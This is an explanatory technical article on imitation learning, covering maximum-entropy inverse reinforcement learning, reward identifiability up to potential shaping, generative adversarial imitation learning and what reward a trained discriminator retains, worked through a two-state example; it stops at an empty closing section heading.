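# Imitation learning without an explicit reward: what adversarial and inverse soft-Q methods return, and whether a usable reward survives

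## Rewards, policies and what makes a recovered reward usable

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the learner, learns a task from recordings of a person or another system, the expert, that already performs it. The recordings may come from drivers in ordinary traffic or from a pilot flying a helicopter. They list the situations the expert met and what the expert did in each, but they contain no scores. People usually use imitation learning because nobody has written down a formula for doing the task well, as with driving.

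The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. It tends to need a great deal of data, as Ho and Ermon point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), because a small error leads the learner into situations the recordings never covered, where it makes more errors. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward, a function that scores states and actions, under which the expert's behaviour makes sense. It then trains a learner to collect that reward. This method produces an explicit reward as a separate function, which people can keep, inspect and reuse.

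Two later families of methods train a learner without fitting an explicit reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the learner against a classifier trained to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. IQ-Learn, from 2021, learns a Q-function, which assigns long-run scores to actions. Either method lets one compute a reward-like score, called an implicit reward, though training never fitted it as a separate function. Whether that score is useful afterwards depends on what one needs a reward for.

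### A world with two states

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule (the dynamics) that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A reward r(s, a) scores taking action a in state s. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the discount as a probability 1 − γ that the process stops for good at each step. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high return.

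The following example has two states, L and R, and two deterministic actions, "stay" and "switch". The starting state is L or R with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. The reward is 1 for a step that begins in R and 0 for a step that begins in L, whatever the action. The example is not from a published source, but its figures can be worked out by hand from the formulas below.

An expert that only maximised reward would go to R and never leave. Real experts are less consistent, and a model in which the expert never errs gives zero probability to most real recordings. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the usual fix, an entropy bonus. At each step the modelled expert receives the reward plus the entropy of its action choice, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Poor actions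 then count as random mistakes. The weight on the bonus is 1 here.

With the bonus in place, the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards is the soft Q-function, and it satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and V is the soft value, the log-sum-exp of the soft Q-values:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The best policy is a softmax, so each action's probability grows exponentially with its Q-value:

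π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The word "soft" refers to the log-sum-exp, which behaves like a maximum when the Q-values are large, as Levine explains. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states that the log-sum-exp is never below the largest Q-value and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Kang also proves that the equations have exactly one solution and that repeated substitution converges to it, with each round multiplying the largest error by at most γ.

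The two-state world can be solved without iteration. Each action in R has a reward 1 higher than the action in L that leads to the same state, so V(R) = V(L) + 1. Substituting that into the equation for L gives V(L) = 0.5 V(L) + log(1 + e^0.5), hence V(L) = 1.948 and V(R) = 2.948. In both states, the action that leads to R has a Q-value 0.5 higher than the other action, so the expert's softmax policy chooses it with probability 0.622. This policy maximizes the sum of reward and entropy. Averaged over the two starting states, it gets 1.122 in reward and 1.326 in entropy, a total of 2.448. Always heading for R gets 1.5 in reward and no entropy, and tossing a coin gets 1 in reward and 1.386 in entropy, a total of 2.386.

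The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. Scaled to sum to 1, the expert's occupancy measure is 0.349 for staying in R, 0.273 for switching from L to R, 0.212 for switching out of R and 0.166 for staying in L. Ho and Ermon, who leave out the scaling, rely on the known result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure also matches the expert's policy.

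### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards. The recordings supply the policy, and the task is to find the reward. In the maximum-entropy version, which goes back to Brian Ziebart's work, the aim is a reward under which the expert does at least as well as any rival, entropy included. Write E_π[r] for the return of policy π under reward r and H(π) for its discounted entropy. Ho and Ermon state the problem in costs; with the sign turned round, it is to choose r so as to maximise

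E_expert[r] − max over π of ( E_π[r] + H(π) )

Gleave and Toyer reach the same problem by starting from feature matching. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance to the kerb, and choose the policy with the highest entropy among those whose expected feature totals equal the expert's. The Lagrange multipliers that enforce this match are the weights of a reward. Gleave and Toyer show that, for such linear rewards, the procedure is also a maximum-likelihood fit to the demonstrations.

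Their algorithm starts with a guessed reward and solves the soft Bellman equation for the policy that is best under it. It then compares that policy's expected feature totals with the expert's, raises the weight of each feature whose total is higher for the expert, lowers the other weights, and repeats with the new reward.

In the two-state world, let the reward be an unknown number w for each step that begins in R, and start from w = 0. The best policy for that w chooses between its two options with equal probability, and its discounted count of steps in R is 1, compared with 1.122 for the expert. With a step size of 1, w rises by the difference, to 0.122. The best policy for the new w favours R slightly, so the difference becomes slightly smaller. After 37 rounds, w is within 0.01 of the true value, 1.

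Each of those rounds needed a newly solved policy. Solving for the policy is trivial with two states, but in a robot simulator it takes a whole reinforcement learning run. Gleave and Toyer call this step extremely expensive, and the loop repeats it after every change to the reward. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) describes the same "nested loop", in which each outer update of the cost function requires an inner reinforcement learning run to convergence, with all the environment interaction that involves.

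*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, in the worst case, the traditional algorithms need a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the length of the task. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which the states form a binary tree and the expert always turns left. Partway through training, the guessed reward may put a spurious bonus on a random leaf, and the learner has to search the tree to find it. A tree twenty decisions deep has about a million leaves. Starting the learner's practice from states in the expert's recordings reduces the number of interactions to a polynomial per round, although in the worst case errors then compound with the square of the task's length. These bounds describe hard cases, and ordinary tasks may be far easier. They do show that the difficulty comes partly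 from the problem itself, since the inner search covers the whole environment when the expert used only a small part of it.

Guided cost learning, an approximation that Gleave and Toyer also describe, needs less computation because it takes only a few reinforcement learning steps after each reward update. It corrects for the unfinished policy by reweighting that policy's samples. Ho and Ermon asked why we should learn a reward at all, since people often judge inverse reinforcement learning by how well the final policy acts.

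### What behaviour leaves open

Even with unlimited computation and exact knowledge of the expert's policy, the reward is not uniquely determined. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Ng and Russell with the observation that infinitely many rewards can fit one policy in one environment. The problem is severe when the expert is flawless and there is no entropy bonus. A constant reward then makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

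The entropy bonus helps because an expert that randomises reveals how strongly it prefers one action to another. The logarithm of the ratio of two action probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values, so the probabilities also determine the scale of the reward. If all rewards doubled, the soft expert in the two-state world would raise its probability of heading for R from 0.622 to 0.731, while a flawless maximiser would behave as before.

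Under the same dynamics and discount, two rewards on states and actions produce the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Potential shaping adds Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)] to the reward, where Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for economists' models of choice over time, and the version with an entropy bonus to Cao and colleagues.

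The proof is short. Take logarithms in the softmax rule and put in the soft Bellman equation:

log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

If rewards r₁ and r₂, with soft values V₁ and V₂, lead to the same policy, the left-hand side is the same for both. Subtracting one equation from the other gives r₁ − r₂ = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)], where Φ = V₁ − V₂. So the two rewards differ by potential shaping.

Conversely, adding the shaping term for any Φ to a reward r leaves the policy unchanged. If Q is the soft Q-function for r, then Q + Φ(s) is the soft Q-function for the shaped reward. Adding Φ(s′) to every Q-value in s′ raises the log-sum-exp there by exactly Φ(s′), so the future value gains γ E[Φ(s′)]. This cancels the amount the shaping term subtracts, and the soft Bellman equation holds. In the softmax, the new factor exp Φ(s) multiplies the weight of every action in the state equally, so it cancels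 when the weights are normalized.

Cao and colleagues also count how much of the reward the policy leaves undetermined. The reward in the two-state world consists of four numbers, one for each state-action pair. The policy supplies only two independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so Φ(L) and Φ(R) remain free. Here are five rewards that all produce the same expert, which heads for R with probability 0.622.

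| Reward | L, stay | L, switch | R, stay | R, switch | Φ(L) | Φ(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for a move that ends in R | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| "Stay" pays 0 by decree | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Gradient updates from a table of zeros | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Logarithm of the policy | −0.974 | −0.474 | −0.474 | −0.974 | −1.948 | −2.948 |

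The row of gradient updates shows what the loop from the previous section returns when it takes small steps and the reward is a free table instead of a single number w. The loop found the true reward earlier only because the single-number form allowed no other. With a free table it converges just as well, but the updates never move the table in a shaping direction, so the starting point determines which member of the family the loop returns.

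Economists remove this freedom by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known, which fixes Φ. Kang explains that in a classic study of bus engines, this action is replacing the engine, whose cost the model takes as given. The approach works only to the extent that the assumed value is right. In the two-state world, assuming that "stay" has zero reward gives a unique answer, with a positive reward for entering R and a negative reward for leaving it.

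More evidence can also make the reward identifiable. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward determine it up to a constant if the agents' dynamics or discounts differ enough. In the two-state world, a second expert with the same reward and a discount of 0.9 would be enough. Such pairs of recordings are hard to obtain in practice.

All of this assumes that the expert is a softmax agent with a known discount and entropy weight. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the relation between human preferences and human behaviour is too complex for any simple model to capture fully. In the example, an analyst who correctly assumes that only the state matters, but takes the discount to be 0.25, will conclude that R has a reward of 2. An analyst who mistakenly doubles the entropy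 weight will conclude the same. Both will reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly, so neither can detect the error from the recordings.

### Three tests for a usable reward

Because so many rewards fit the same behaviour, it is more practical to ask whether a recovered reward is usable than whether it is the true one. As a working definition, a recovered reward is usable if a new policy trained on it reproduces the expert's behaviour, if it still rewards the right behaviour when the dynamics change, and if a person can examine it to predict or modify what a learner will do.

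Gleave and Toyer take reproducing the behaviour as the objective of inverse reinforcement learning. Re-optimisation checks whether a reward meets it, by freezing the reward, discarding the policy trained alongside it, and training a new one from scratch. All five rows of the table pass. In theory the check is easy to pass, because the logarithm of any policy that gives every action some probability is a reward that passes, as the log-policy row shows. A score from an approximate or unfinished training run may still fail, so the check is worth running.

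The demand about changed dynamics goes back at least to 1976, when the economist Robert Lucas, cited by Cao and colleagues, argued that people's decision rules shift when their circumstances do, so past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Predicting behaviour in a new setting requires the reward the agent actually faces. Suppose the two-state world changes so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" leaves it in place. A learner newly trained on the true reward still heads for R with probability 0.622. A learner trained on any of the other four tables now heads for L, with a probability between 0.574 and 0.818, because those tables encode the old dynamics as well as the goal.

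How the reward is stored matters here. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping is harmless under all dynamics if the reward is a function of the state, the action and the state that actually follows. A reward stored as "0.5 on arrival in R" therefore still works after the rewiring, but the same reward flattened into a table of states and actions does not, because the table was computed from where each action led under the old transitions.

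Inspection is the least exact of the three and is a matter of degree. Kang's examples include health economists who want to measure how physicians implicitly weigh risk against benefit in their treatment decisions. A policy that only copied the physicians would help them little, because that weighting is in the reward. In the two-state world, the true reward assigns 1 to R. Someone who wants the learner to avoid R can change that 1 to −1, retrain, and know roughly what to expect. The four numbers in the log-policy row restate what the expert does, so editing them sensibly would require working out the desired policy first.

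## How generative adversarial imitation learning trains a policy

Ho and Ermon arrived at GAIL by asking which policy would result from running inverse reinforcement learning to completion and then training a learner on the resulting reward. A direct description of that policy would let an algorithm aim for it without the nested loop.

### From two optimisation problems to one

A reward that can be any function at all will overfit a finite set of recordings, so Ho and Ermon add a regulariser ψ(r), a convex penalty on the reward. With the sign again turned from costs to rewards, inverse reinforcement learning now chooses r to maximise

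E_expert[r] − max over π of ( E_π[r] + H(π) ) − ψ(r)

The reward is chosen to make the expert's return exceed the learner's by as much as possible, and the policy is chosen to make that difference as small as possible while keeping its entropy high. A policy's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of its occupancy measure times the reward, so the objective is convex in the learner's occupancy measure ρ_π and concave in the reward. By a standard minimax theorem, the order of the two choices therefore makes no difference. The solution is a saddle point, a policy and a reward that each cannot be improved while the other stays fixed. Inverse reinforcement learning finds this reward, and reinforcement learning on the reward then finds the policy.

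Ho and Ermon solve the same problem in the other order, with the policy on the outside:

minimise over π: ψ*(ρ_expert − ρ_π) − H(π)

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of the regulariser ψ. Its value is the maximum, over all possible rewards, of the expert's score minus the learner's score minus that reward's penalty. A high value means that some reward with a modest penalty clearly separates the two behaviours. So ψ* acts as a distance between the occupancy measures, and the regulariser determines which differences count. The reward now appears only inside the calculation of this distance. The entropy term makes the minimising policy unique.

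Different regularisers give different imitation methods. With a constant penalty, any mismatch makes the distance infinite, because the reward that exposes it can be scaled up without limit. The learner then has to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. This is no use in a large environment, where most state-action pairs never occur in the recordings and exact matching would forbid the learner from visiting them. At the other extreme, the older apprenticeship-learning methods allow only weighted sums of a few chosen features as rewards. They cope with large environments but can fail to imitate the expert if none of the allowed rewards explains its behaviour.

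The regulariser that Ho and Ermon propose allows any reward that is positive everywhere. Its penalty is the average of r − log(1 − e^(−r)) over the expert's state-action pairs. The first part of the penalty cancels the expert's return, and the expression inside the distance becomes

E_expert[log(1 − e^(−r))] − E_π[r]

Now define D(s, a) = 1 − e^(−r(s, a)). Every positive reward corresponds to a D between 0 and 1, and the expression turns into

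E_expert[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)]

This is the negative of the usual log loss for a classifier that takes a state-action pair and outputs the probability D that it came from the expert. Searching for the reward that best separates expert and learner is therefore the same as training this classifier, called the discriminator, to tell them apart. The method takes its name from generative adversarial networks, which similarly train an image generator against a classifier that distinguishes real images from generated ones.

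The best discriminator sets D = ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_π) for each state-action pair. Kang derives this by setting the derivative to zero at each pair, and shows that the resulting score, for occupancy measures that sum to 1, is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. That divergence is the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences from each occupancy measure to their midpoint. It is zero only when the two measures are identical and never exceeds log 2. GAIL looks for the policy that minimises this divergence minus λ times the policy's entropy, where λ is a weight.

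Papers define D differently. Ho and Ermon use it for the probability that a pair came from the *learner*, and treat log D as a cost. Here D is the probability that the pair came from the expert, as in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), and the matching reward is −log(1 − D). The two versions are equivalent, but using D from one with the reward formula from the other rewards the learner for being easy to tell from the expert.

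### One training round

GAIL starts with recorded expert demonstrations, an untrained policy network and an untrained discriminator network. Each round begins by running the current policy in the environment and recording the state-action pairs it visits. The discriminator then takes a gradient step that raises its output D on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the learner's. The algorithm uses the updated discriminator to give each of the learner's pairs a reward of −log(1 − D). Finally, a reinforcement learning step changes the policy to collect more of that reward.

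We can follow this in the two-state world by assuming a perfect discriminator at each round. The learner starts by choosing its action with a fair coin toss in each state, so its occupancy measure is 0.25 for every state-action pair.

| First round | L, stay | L, switch | R, stay | R, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's occupancy | 0.166 | 0.273 | 0.349 | 0.212 |
| Learner's occupancy | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
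| D | 0.399 | 0.522 | 0.583 | 0.459 |
| Reward, −log(1 − D) | 0.508 | 0.738 | 0.874 | 0.614 |

The highest rewards go to the pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner does. Suppose the policy step adds each action's expected return under these rewards to that action's log-probability, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The learner's probability of heading for R then rises from 0.5 to 0.580 in R and to 0.572 in L. After three such rounds, this probability is within 0.01 of the expert's 0.622 in both states, although no round trained a policy to convergence.

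Each table of rewards is used for one policy step, then replaced in the next round. In the third round, all four rewards lie between 0.658 and 0.714, because the learner already behaves much like the expert and the discriminator can barely tell the two apart. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* presents the policy step as a function that takes the current policy's parameters and a reward function as inputs. GAIL uses each reward only as an input to this step and returns the trained policy.

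The policy must also change slowly. If the learner fully optimised the first table, it would always head for R and stay there. The next perfect discriminator would then set D to 1, and the reward to infinity, for the two actions the learner had just stopped taking. To stop noisy gradient estimates from pushing the policy too far, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the action probabilities can change in one step.

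GAIL removes the inner loop, but it still needs many environment samples. Ho and Ermon report that it used about as many as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward. GAIL saves samples compared with inverse reinforcement learning, which may repeat a run of that size after every change to the reward.

### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a three-dimensional humanoid walk. They trained the experts with TRPO on each task's true cost function, then sampled trajectories from them in sets of several sizes. Each trajectory held only about 50 state-action pairs, so a set of four for Reacher, a task with a simulated robot arm, contained roughly 200 pairs. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with two apprenticeship-learning algorithms that used restricted rewards and got exactly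 as much environment interaction as GAIL.

On the three classic tasks (cartpole, acrobot and mountain car), GAIL beat all the other methods. On most of the larger tasks, it reached at least 70% of the expert's performance with nearly every set of demonstrations. The widest gap was on the humanoid, where GAIL equalled the expert at every dataset size tested and behavioural cloning never passed 60%. With enough data, behavioural cloning reached satisfactory performance on four other walking and running tasks, and on Reacher it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

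The entropy weight λ was zero on every task except Reacher, where a weight of 0.001 gave a small but statistically significant improvement with four trajectories. Eight of the nine experiments therefore omitted the entropy bonus, which the derivation requires for a unique answer. Without it, the Jensen-Shannon term still has its minimum where the two occupancy measures match, and the results suggest that this was enough in practice. The successful algorithm therefore differed from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, although its derivation starts there.

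These conditions were also favourable because each expert was a neural network trained in the same simulator and by the same reinforcement learning method as its imitator. The imitator could therefore certainly learn a policy very like the expert's, which is not guaranteed when the demonstrator is human.

### What half a million training runs found

By 2021 researchers had proposed many variants of GAIL, often changing several things at once. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effects of these changes. They built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways of regularising the discriminator, and trained over 500,000 agents with randomly drawn settings. Five of the ten tasks involved simulated bodies learning to move, and in the other five a simulated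 five-fingered hand aligned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. Every task had 11 demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth state-action pair. For each option, they reported roughly the performance a user could expect from the best of 13 random configurations, averaged over training so that fast learners scored higher.

Rescaling the observations to zero mean and unit variance, a detail papers tend to mention only in passing, often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and could help or hurt depending on the task. Algorithms that reuse old experience needed much less interaction with the environment than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns almost entirely from recent data. Orsini and colleagues found that starting from a behaviourally cloned policy helped very little in most environments, because the untrained discriminator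 and value network quickly degraded that policy. Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up learning considerably.

They also examined the common worry that an overly accurate discriminator stops the learner from improving. On the four easiest locomotion tasks, the learner could achieve excellent results without explicit regularisation. Regularisation helped on the harder tasks, though ordinary techniques such as dropout and weight decay often did about as well as methods designed for adversarial training. Without regularisation inside the network, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate at least a hundred times lower than the policy's.

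The finding most relevant to later use of these methods is that the best settings differed between human demonstrations and synthetic ones, recorded from agents trained by reinforcement learning. Orsini and colleagues had both kinds for the door and hammer tasks. More regularisation and smaller discriminators worked better with human demonstrations, and the ranking of reward formulas also changed. Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states usually helped with synthetic demonstrations, but it was better to leave the actions out with human ones.

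Part of the explanation is that people pause to think, and that the human operators decided for themselves when a task was finished. Their recordings therefore varied in length, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. A classifier can use these timing differences to separate human from learner without measuring how well either performs the task. Two environments are limited evidence for a general rule, as Orsini and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the human hammer recordings probably showed failed attempts. Still, the result weakens any claim about imitating people that rests only on synthetic experts, including claims based on the original GAIL benchmarks.

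A smaller comparison from the same year, *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2021), was much less encouraging. It tested GAIL against behavioural cloning and several other methods on four simulated robots, with the same tuning budget for every method. GAIL did badly on two of the robots. Its mean return on Hopper, a one-legged robot, was 13, against 1,006 for behavioural cloning, and on HalfCheetah it was −863 against 509. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank advise trying non-adversarial methods first.

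Their conditions help to explain the contrast. Behavioural cloning improves with data, and here it had about 50,000 state-action pairs, far more than in Ho and Ermon's experiments. The reinforcement learning step was also weak. On the Walker2D robot, PPO scored 536 even with the true reward, about half the average return of the recordings. These four robots have the same names as the four that Orsini and colleagues found easiest, although the simulator was different. The two studies suggest that GAIL can imitate well on such tasks, but the result depends heavily on tuning and on the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm.

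### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly keeps the training round and tries to make it more stable. One weak point is the reward formula, −log(1 − D), which rises without limit as D approaches 1. As the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains, a discriminator that becomes overconfident early in training can therefore give very large rewards to poor actions. One remedy is to clip the reward at a fixed threshold, though Orsini and colleagues had seen only small gains from clipping with this formula.

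*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies adversarial training to language-model reasoning. Besides clipping, it trains the discriminator on examples stored over many rounds and takes several discriminator gradient steps for each policy update, so that the discriminator can keep up with the changing policy. The last two measures fit the 2021 ablation, in which large stores of past experience worked best and extra discriminator training helped slightly on the hand tasks.

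Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the reward formula itself. They split the discriminator's contribution into two stages. The first estimates x, the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the learner's, and the second converts x into a reward. Most earlier work had improved the first stage. For the second, they had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write new formulas by combining and altering existing ones. They trained a policy with each candidate and kept the formulas whose policies ended up closest to the expert's recordings. The search tried 200 candidates in three hours on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, and returned

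r = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

On that game, the new formula brought the learner's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL did and raised the normalised score by 12.5%. It also beat the older formulas on two other simplified Atari games. On simulated robots it did better by most measures, though its median score was slightly below that of AIRL, an adversarial method designed to recover a reward. The new formula beat GAIL under three of the five ways of regularising the discriminator and did worse under the other two. All the demonstrations came from trained agents, so these experiments don't show how well the formula works with data from humans.

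Chirra and colleagues attribute the gain to how little the new formula rewards bad behaviour. During training, x mostly lies between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2, where the learner acts almost at random. At x = −2, GAIL's formula still gives a reward of 0.127, about 18% of its reward for a perfect match. The new formula gives 0.002, less than 1% of its reward for a match. Its reward also never exceeds 1, so no single action can produce a huge reward.

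Despite this improvement, the new formula lacks the theoretical guarantees of the original derivation because, as Chirra and colleagues acknowledge, it does not correspond to any valid divergence in the family that includes Jensen-Shannon. The search also scores each formula only by the final policy it produces, not by whether the reward describes what the expert was trying to achieve. This is a reasonable test for a formula that exists only to train a policy.

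Numerical stability does not ensure good imitation either. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a table-top game in which a peg strikes a ball, reports a GAIL run of about five million steps with several stabilising measures. The discriminator's loss settled near 0.68 and its accuracy at 55–60%, close to the 0.693 and 50% expected from guessing. Values like these can also occur when the learner matches the expert, but this learner played poorly. The discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball, but it gave the learner only a weak signal.

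Some robotics researchers now use the discriminator for only part of the reward. In *Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space* (2026), a four-legged robot learns from a weighted sum of three terms. The discriminator supplies a "style" term, which rewards movement that resembles the reference motions. Hand-written terms reward the robot for following the commanded velocity, lifting its feet higher in the air and moving smoothly. The hand-written terms therefore define the task, and imitation affects only how the robot moves.

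## What the discriminator still says after training

GAIL's users normally keep the policy and discard the discriminator because, as *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi et al., 2020) explains, the discriminator's reward cannot train a new policy from scratch once training has converged. A short proof shows this for an ideal training run. Real runs seldom meet the ideal conditions, so a real discriminator may retain more information than the proof allows, though that information may not be about the task.

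### Why an exact match leaves a constant

At each state-action pair, the best discriminator sets D to ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_π), the value at which the derivative of ρ_expert log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) is zero. In terms of odds, this is

D / (1 − D) = ρ_expert / ρ_π

The odds that a state-action pair came from the expert are the ratio of the expert's occupancy measure to the learner's, and every common reward formula is a function of that ratio. GAIL's −log(1 − D), for instance, equals log(1 + ρ_expert/ρ_π). Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues explain in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this reward draws the learner towards pairs it visits too rarely and away from pairs it visits too often. A pair that is essential to the task can still receive an ordinary reward because the learner already visits it as often as the expert does.

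If the learner matches the expert exactly, their occupancy measures are equal, and the discriminator's output D is 0.5 at every state-action pair they visit. GAIL's reward is then log 2, or 0.693, at each of these pairs. In a task that never ends, a constant reward gives every policy the same return, so a new learner with an entropy bonus would choose its actions at random.

Ni and colleagues attribute the difference between GAIL and inverse reinforcement learning to which component is optimized against the other. In inverse reinforcement learning, the policy is the best response to the current reward, so retraining on the final reward leads back to the final policy. In GAIL, the discriminator is the best response to the current policy, so it changes whenever the policy does.

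### What the entropy bonus leaves behind

An exact match to the expert's policy does not optimize GAIL's objective when the entropy weight λ is above zero. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) model training as a pair of differential equations, one for the discriminator and one for the policy, and check whether both stay constant when the policy matches the expert's and D is 0.5. The discriminator stays constant, but the policy moves away from the expert's because the entropy term makes it more random. This effect disappears when λ = 0. Luo and colleagues conclude that GAIL with an entropy term cannot converge to the expert's policy, even with unlimited data and model capacity.

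The ideal problem still has a saddle point, at a policy slightly more random than the expert's. With the discriminator fixed there, that policy maximises

E_π[−log(1 − D)] + λH(π)

This is ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus and −log(1 − D) as the reward. The learned policy is therefore soft-optimal for the frozen discriminator's reward, and a new learner with the same λ would arrive at the same policy. In this case the discriminator passes the re-optimisation test, at least for recovering the learner's policy, which is close but not equal to the expert's.

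The two-state world shows how large the remaining signal is. The expert heads for R with probability 0.622. Solving for the saddle point at three entropy weights gives:

| Entropy weight λ | Learner heads for R | Lowest reward (L, stay) | Highest reward (R, stay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.546 in L, 0.548 in R | 0.569 | 0.796 |
| 0.1 | 0.606 | 0.663 | 0.714 |
| 0.001 | 0.622 | 0.6928 | 0.6934 |

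As λ shrinks, the imitation improves and the reward flattens towards 0.693, but the pattern in the reward survives at an ever smaller scale. If we subtract 0.693 from each reward and divide by λ, the four values approach −0.36 for staying in L, 0.04 for leaving L, 0.24 for staying in R and −0.17 for leaving R. These are the true reward plus potential shaping, with Φ(L) = −0.72 and Φ(R) = −1.53. So in exact arithmetic, GAIL with a tiny entropy weight contains a maximum-entropy reward for the expert.

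Recovering the reward from the discriminator is difficult in practice. At the smallest weight in the table, which Ho and Ermon used on Reacher, the highest and lowest rewards differ by only 0.0006. A neural network trained with noisy gradient steps on a few hundred expert pairs could hardly resolve a difference that small. The new learner also has to use the right entropy weight. If it trains on the λ = 0.1 signal with a weight of 1, it heads for R with probability 0.511, barely better than chance.

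Luo and colleagues treat the residual mismatch as a defect and add a control term that pulls the discriminator towards 0.5 and cancels the policy's drift. They prove stability only for a simplified one-step version. On five simulated robots, a practical form of the term sped up convergence and reduced oscillation. The term helps imitation, but it also pushes the discriminator towards a constant output, which is useless for retraining.

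### Freezing the signal before the end

Earlier in training, the learner differs more from the expert, so there is more for the discriminator to detect. We can freeze the discriminator from the first round in the two-state world, when the learner still chooses each action with probability 1/2, and use its log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), as the reward for a new learner with an entropy weight of 1. The table compares this reward with three other frozen signals.

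| Frozen signal | L, stay | L, switch | R, stay | R, switch | New learner heads for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, log-odds | −0.41 | 0.09 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.651 |
| First round, −log(1 − D) | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.572 in L, 0.580 in R |
| Mixed past data, log-odds | −0.23 | 0.04 | 0.15 | −0.09 | 0.582 in L, 0.575 in R |
| Exact match, log-odds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Used as a reward, the log-odds from the first round overshoot the expert's 0.622 because they also reward being in states the expert visits often. An occupancy measure is the frequency of a state times the probability of the action in it, so against a uniform learner the log-odds are the log of the expert's policy plus the log of how often the expert is in that state, up to a constant. The log-policy term is a shaped version of the true reward and would reproduce the expert exactly by itself. The state-frequency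 term adds a bonus of 0.246 for being in R, even though the log-policy term already accounts for the value of getting there. The same discriminator undershoots with GAIL's original formula, so the reward depends on the choice of formula as well as on the frozen discriminator.

The mixed-data row represents a common practice. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) reuse experience by training the discriminator on a buffer of pairs from the whole run, not just from the latest policy. Their method cuts the number of environment interactions by a factor of about 10 on average. They found that it worked well without the correction that would restore the comparison with the current policy, so the final discriminator still compares the expert with the learner's earlier mistakes. The table assumes that half the buffer comes from the coin-tossing learner and half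 from one that already matches the expert. Re-optimisation on that signal recovers roughly two-thirds of the expert's preference for R.

Real discriminators may thus retain more information than the 0.5 result suggests, but how much depends on what is in the buffer. Freezing the discriminator early is also risky. The coin-tossing learner visits every pair that the expert does, but in a large environment, an untrained learner may hardly overlap with the expert at all. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that the discriminator then quickly classifies every transition correctly, so the policy gets no informative reward. Under GAIL's formula, the reward is then close to zero wherever the learner goes.

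### Pairs that nobody visited

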